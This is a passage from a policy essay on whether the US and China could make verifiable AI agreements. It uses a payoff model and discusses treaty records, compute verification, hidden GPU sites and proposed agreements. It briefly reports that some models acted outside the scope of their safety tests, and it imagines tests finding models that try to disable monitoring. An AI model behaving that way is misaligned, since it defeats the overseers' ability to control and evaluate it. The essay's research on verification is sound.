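A government that planned to race would still promise to hold back, because with L at 0.4 it would get 3.6 points instead of 0.6 if its rival believed the promise. An honest government would make the same promise, so the promise is little evidence of what a government plans to do. IFP, an American think tank, similarly says that each party may have an incentive to claim it is managing the risks of automating AI research without actually managing them.

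In political science, a costly signal is a step that only a sincere government would be likely to take. To be convincing, the step has to do more harm to a cheat than to an honest government. In the model, a dishonest government gains 3 points if its rival believes it and an honest one gains 2.4, so the dishonest one would accept a larger loss to be believed, and a large loss alone doesn't show sincerity. Inspections work well because a government that has kept its promise loses some privacy, whereas a cheat loses its secret project.

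Washington's delay of GPT-5.6 suggests that officials' estimate of L is not trivial. The delay is weaker evidence that they would keep a bargain with Beijing, because they acted for their own reasons and could reverse the policy at any time.

### Why each side doubts the other's word

A government that cannot yet inspect its rival has to judge that rival partly by its record. McGuire, once the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia, writes that China has long refused substantive arms control with the United States and has a poor record of keeping the commitments it makes. He doesn't name the broken commitments, though the 2015 pledge on commercial hacking is a likely candidate. Beijing also lets other disputes interrupt arms control. In July 2024, two months after the Geneva meeting on AI, it suspended nuclear talks with Washington to protest American arms sales to Taiwan.

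China could be reluctant without acting in bad faith, because it has far fewer nuclear warheads than the United States or Russia and a freeze would keep it behind. If, for the same reason, mutual restraint on AI were worth only 1.5 points to China, then with L at 0.4, d would have to exceed 70 percent before Beijing preferred to comply. China has accepted some limits that apply to everyone. In 1996 it signed the treaty banning nuclear tests, and it has announced no test since, although neither it nor the United States has ratified the treaty.

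Beijing also has reason to doubt Washington's commitments. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, the nuclear deal with Iran in 2018, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019 and the Open Skies Treaty in 2020. It left the INF Treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile, which is roughly how a country in the model would respond to cheating. The Iran deal is a more troubling precedent, because Trump withdrew after international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits.

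American AI policy has also been changeable. The United States voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and against another in 2025. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* says Trump has sent mixed messages, rejecting calls to slow down while his administration set up a "strident" review of new models. A Chinese negotiator could reasonably ask whether Trump would keep an American promise, and whether his successor would.

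Judging by both records, the safer agreements are those that are useful from the first day and do little damage if the other side walks out. A limit on AI development is riskier, because a country that had held back for two years could not get that time back if its rival withdrew.

### How well could each side watch the other?

Verification can raise d. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, rated several possible agreements by whether states could verify them now and after five years of serious effort. States could already verify an agreement to share knowledge of AI risks, if they accepted that the other side might misuse that knowledge. They could not yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but probably could after the five years. Even then, the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons would be limited.

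These ratings rest on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that companies can train a model across many small sites and that militaries will use AI for secret work. Harack and colleagues also point out that new ways of checking missiles helped make the INF Treaty possible in 1987, so better verification methods can help make agreements possible as well as check compliance with them.

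A country checking on AI has to find out whether its rival is telling the truth about its known data centres and whether it has hidden ones. For the known sites, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research institute RAND, describe six fairly independent methods:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
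- sensors that measure things like power use
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- ordinary intelligence work

A data centre's owner would declare what work the centre had run. Sensors would show whether that work accounted for the computing power the site had used, and a trusted computer would rerun a small sample to check whether the results matched. IFP compares these spot checks to tax audits, which deter cheating without examining every receipt.

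Baker and colleagues think the methods that rely on people could be ready soonest. Determined states could probably get around the chips and devices until researchers have done much more work on them. Whistleblowing may work unevenly, since a Chinese engineer would take a grave risk by reporting a violation to foreigners. But several weak methods can be more effective together. If three independent methods each had a 10 percent chance of exposing a cheat, there would be a 27 percent chance that at least one succeeded, which is above the model's threshold when L is 0.4.

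Hidden sites are the harder problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) measures their size in H100s, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment, which satellites can usually spot. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 would fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

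Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a state actively hides them. Their estimate of what satellites can detect rests on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect more. Underwater data centers are another possible hiding place, but *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) notes that nobody yet knows whether a state could build one large enough to train a frontier model.

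How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit. Of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the strictest would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and the loosest would allow up to 10^27. An H100 might manage about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, a hidden site with 10,000 of them would need nearly eight years to break the loosest limit, but only three days to break the strictest. Even the shipping container could break the strictest limit in under ten months. A stricter limit might prevent more danger, but it is much harder to verify. Verification will also get harder as better algorithms let developers build dangerous models with less computing power.

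Inspectors can help an agreement hold by slowing down cheating, even if they can't prevent it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests aiming to make a banned training run take more than 100 times as long as it otherwise would. A country that needed years instead of weeks to cheat would give its rival many more chances to notice.

Restrictions on chips would not stop researchers from finding more efficient methods. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) looks at how states might check limits on the research itself, and warns that such studies could also guide evaders.

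McGuire's claim that any agreement limiting Chinese AI would be "impossible to verify" is too strong. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that the two countries could verify an agreement without futuristic technology by giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies. IFP agrees that a deal made today would need intrusive measures, such as large-scale inspections. The main obstacle for now is that neither government has shown any willingness to let its rival's auditors into its best laboratories. Better tools would make that access less intrusive, but IFP counts barely 50 people worldwide working on them.

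### Safety work that rivals can share

The two countries could research those tools together. Siddiqui and colleagues identify four ways joint safety research could backfire: it could speed up AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets, or let a partner sabotage shared equipment. They conclude that rivals can more easily cooperate on verification research and written protocols than on shared computing infrastructure or joint tests of models.

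In the early 1960s, the United States explained to the Soviet Union the basic design of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent unauthorised people from setting off a nuclear weapon. The early versions were simple enough to describe without revealing anything about the weapons. Later, in the Joint Verification Experiment, scientists from both countries worked together on methods for checking limits on nuclear tests.

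AI verification tools would create a new risk that one side could hide a flaw in a jointly built device and use it to fake compliance. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Testing methods are a harder case, although Bessent has said he expects the two governments to exchange them. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers have to draw out its best performance, and the techniques they use can also make a model more useful. Telling models to "think step by step" improved their answers on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their products. A precise test for a dangerous ability can also give a hostile developer a target.

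Specialists could avoid most of this by comparing their procedures instead of their best techniques. They could discuss when in development a company tests for hacking ability, how it checks that a result is reliable, and which results would stop a release. They could also work openly on less sensitive problems, such as models that give different answers in different languages. MacCarthy and Schonander would also have them work on defective code and mistaken recommendations that could damage critical infrastructure.

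MacCarthy and Schonander want these exchanges to follow what Matt Sheehan calls a "parallel" approach. Each country would explain what it does and adopt whatever it found useful, without making its safety measures depend on the other's. This suits rivals because they would gain little by cheating. If Beijing handed over a useless test, American specialists could discover that by trying it.

Exchanges could also change each side's estimate of L. If specialists in both countries ran similar tests and found that their newest models tried to disable monitoring, both governments might decide that the danger was greater than they had thought. Reassuring results would make racing look safer and give both sides less reason for restraint, but that is not a reason to avoid running the tests.

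### Five agreements, from least trust to most

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the rivalry leaves any safety talks vulnerable to doubts about intent, access and verification. Some of the main proposals are more vulnerable than others, because a broken promise would do more harm under them.

| Agreement | What a government could lose if its rival cheats | What it would need to check |
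|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | Some time | Nothing beyond the published text |
| Notification of incidents | Hours or days of preparation, if it takes silence as reassurance | Whether warnings match what it sees on its own networks |
| Exchange of testing methods | Some know-how | Whether the methods work at home |
| Joint action against non-state actors | Intelligence about its weaknesses, and sales of open-weight models | Whether its rival polices its own companies |
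| Limits on the pace of development | Possibly its position in AI | Most of its rival's large data centres, including hidden ones |

Definitions, notification and exchanges of methods are confidence-building measures, which Lonergan describes as voluntary ways to reduce secrecy. Bessent similarly spoke of moving "from opaque to more transparency". Under the Helsinki accords of 1975, for example, both Cold War blocs gave notice of military exercises involving more than 25,000 troops, and anyone could see whether the troops appeared. In 1986 the same countries agreed to let inspectors in.

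Confidence-building measures help most when both countries would rather hold back but fear that the other won't. They are also the measures most likely to survive a dispute, since neither side gains much by breaking them. But they would not make racing less rewarding, and Lonergan does not expect them to change the balance of AI power.

A shared definition is the easiest place to start. The Center for American Progress suggests agreeing on a narrow description of a "genuine security threat" and widening it over time. Siddiqui and colleagues think a common definition of an AI incident could make the two countries' reporting systems compatible. That would also make the incident channel more useful, and either country might need to use it to warn the other. The German Marshall Fund lists both Kimi K3, from China's Moonshot, and Google's Gemini among the models that have acted outside the intended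 scope of safety tests.

Joint action against criminals and terrorists needs more trust, because each government would depend on the other to control its own companies. Siddiqui and colleagues cite a modest precedent in the two countries' agreements to cooperate against money laundering through cryptocurrency. With AI, the main difficulty is open-weight models, which China will not want to give up.

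IFP describes a method that might offer a compromise. By removing a very small part of the training data, developers can produce a model that is generally capable but weak in a dangerous field, such as making viruses more harmful. Chinese companies could then continue to publish their models' weights. But a group with enough skill could retrain the model on the missing material, so the method would do more to stop amateurs than well-equipped terrorists. Techniques for proving to a rival which data went into a model are also at an early stage.

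### Slowing the frontier

A limit on the pace of AI development requires the most trust, and its supporters disagree about how far it should go. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes the most demanding version, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but leave today's useful applications alone. This plan would address the danger most directly, but each government would risk falling behind in AI if it failed to find chips that others had hidden.

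The Center for American Progress wants the two governments to begin with discussion, in a regular working group of officials, scientists and companies that would compare how each country already uses tests and restrictions to slow releases. It argues that the two sides don't have to trust each other and need only understand how severe the risk is. According to the payoff model, that is too optimistic. If L is below 1, even a perfect understanding of the risk would not stop either side from racing, and if L is above 1, each still needs some reason to believe that the other will hold back. None of the think tank's five proposals for the September talks was for an inspection system.

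IFP proposes that governments and companies decide in advance which results would show that automated AI research had become too dangerous. One example would be a model finding an efficient way to break a widely used encryption system. If a model produced such a result, companies would move people and chips from the riskiest research to safety work or new products. IFP expects that AI could still improve much faster under this limit than it does today.

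This version has a better chance with both governments, since neither gives up anything until a model crosses the line. An administration that refuses to put "brakes" on AI would also find it easier to accept. But a company could conceal that its model had crossed the line by not testing for it or by hiding the result. A rival would need proof that the company had run the agreed test on its real model, and the tools Baker and colleagues describe cannot yet reliably provide it.

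MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone limits on releases until confidence-building had gradually restored a minimum of trust. This order makes sense if there is time, but the Center for American Progress fears that automated AI research will leave too little. Bessent's plans are closer to the gradual approach. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) describes a dialogue on tests and incidents "without a commitment to slow AI development".

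The two governments could prepare for a limit without deciding whether they want one. IFP recommends using the dialogue to discuss which verification tools each side would accept and where it would allow them. It also proposes a contest in which teams run small clusters of chips under mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without detection or for proving that another team cheated. IFP has American companies and national AI institutes in mind, but a Chinese team could also take part, using chips that neither country regards as sensitive. Each side would then have some evidence of how often it can catch the other cheating, with much less at stake than under a real treaty.
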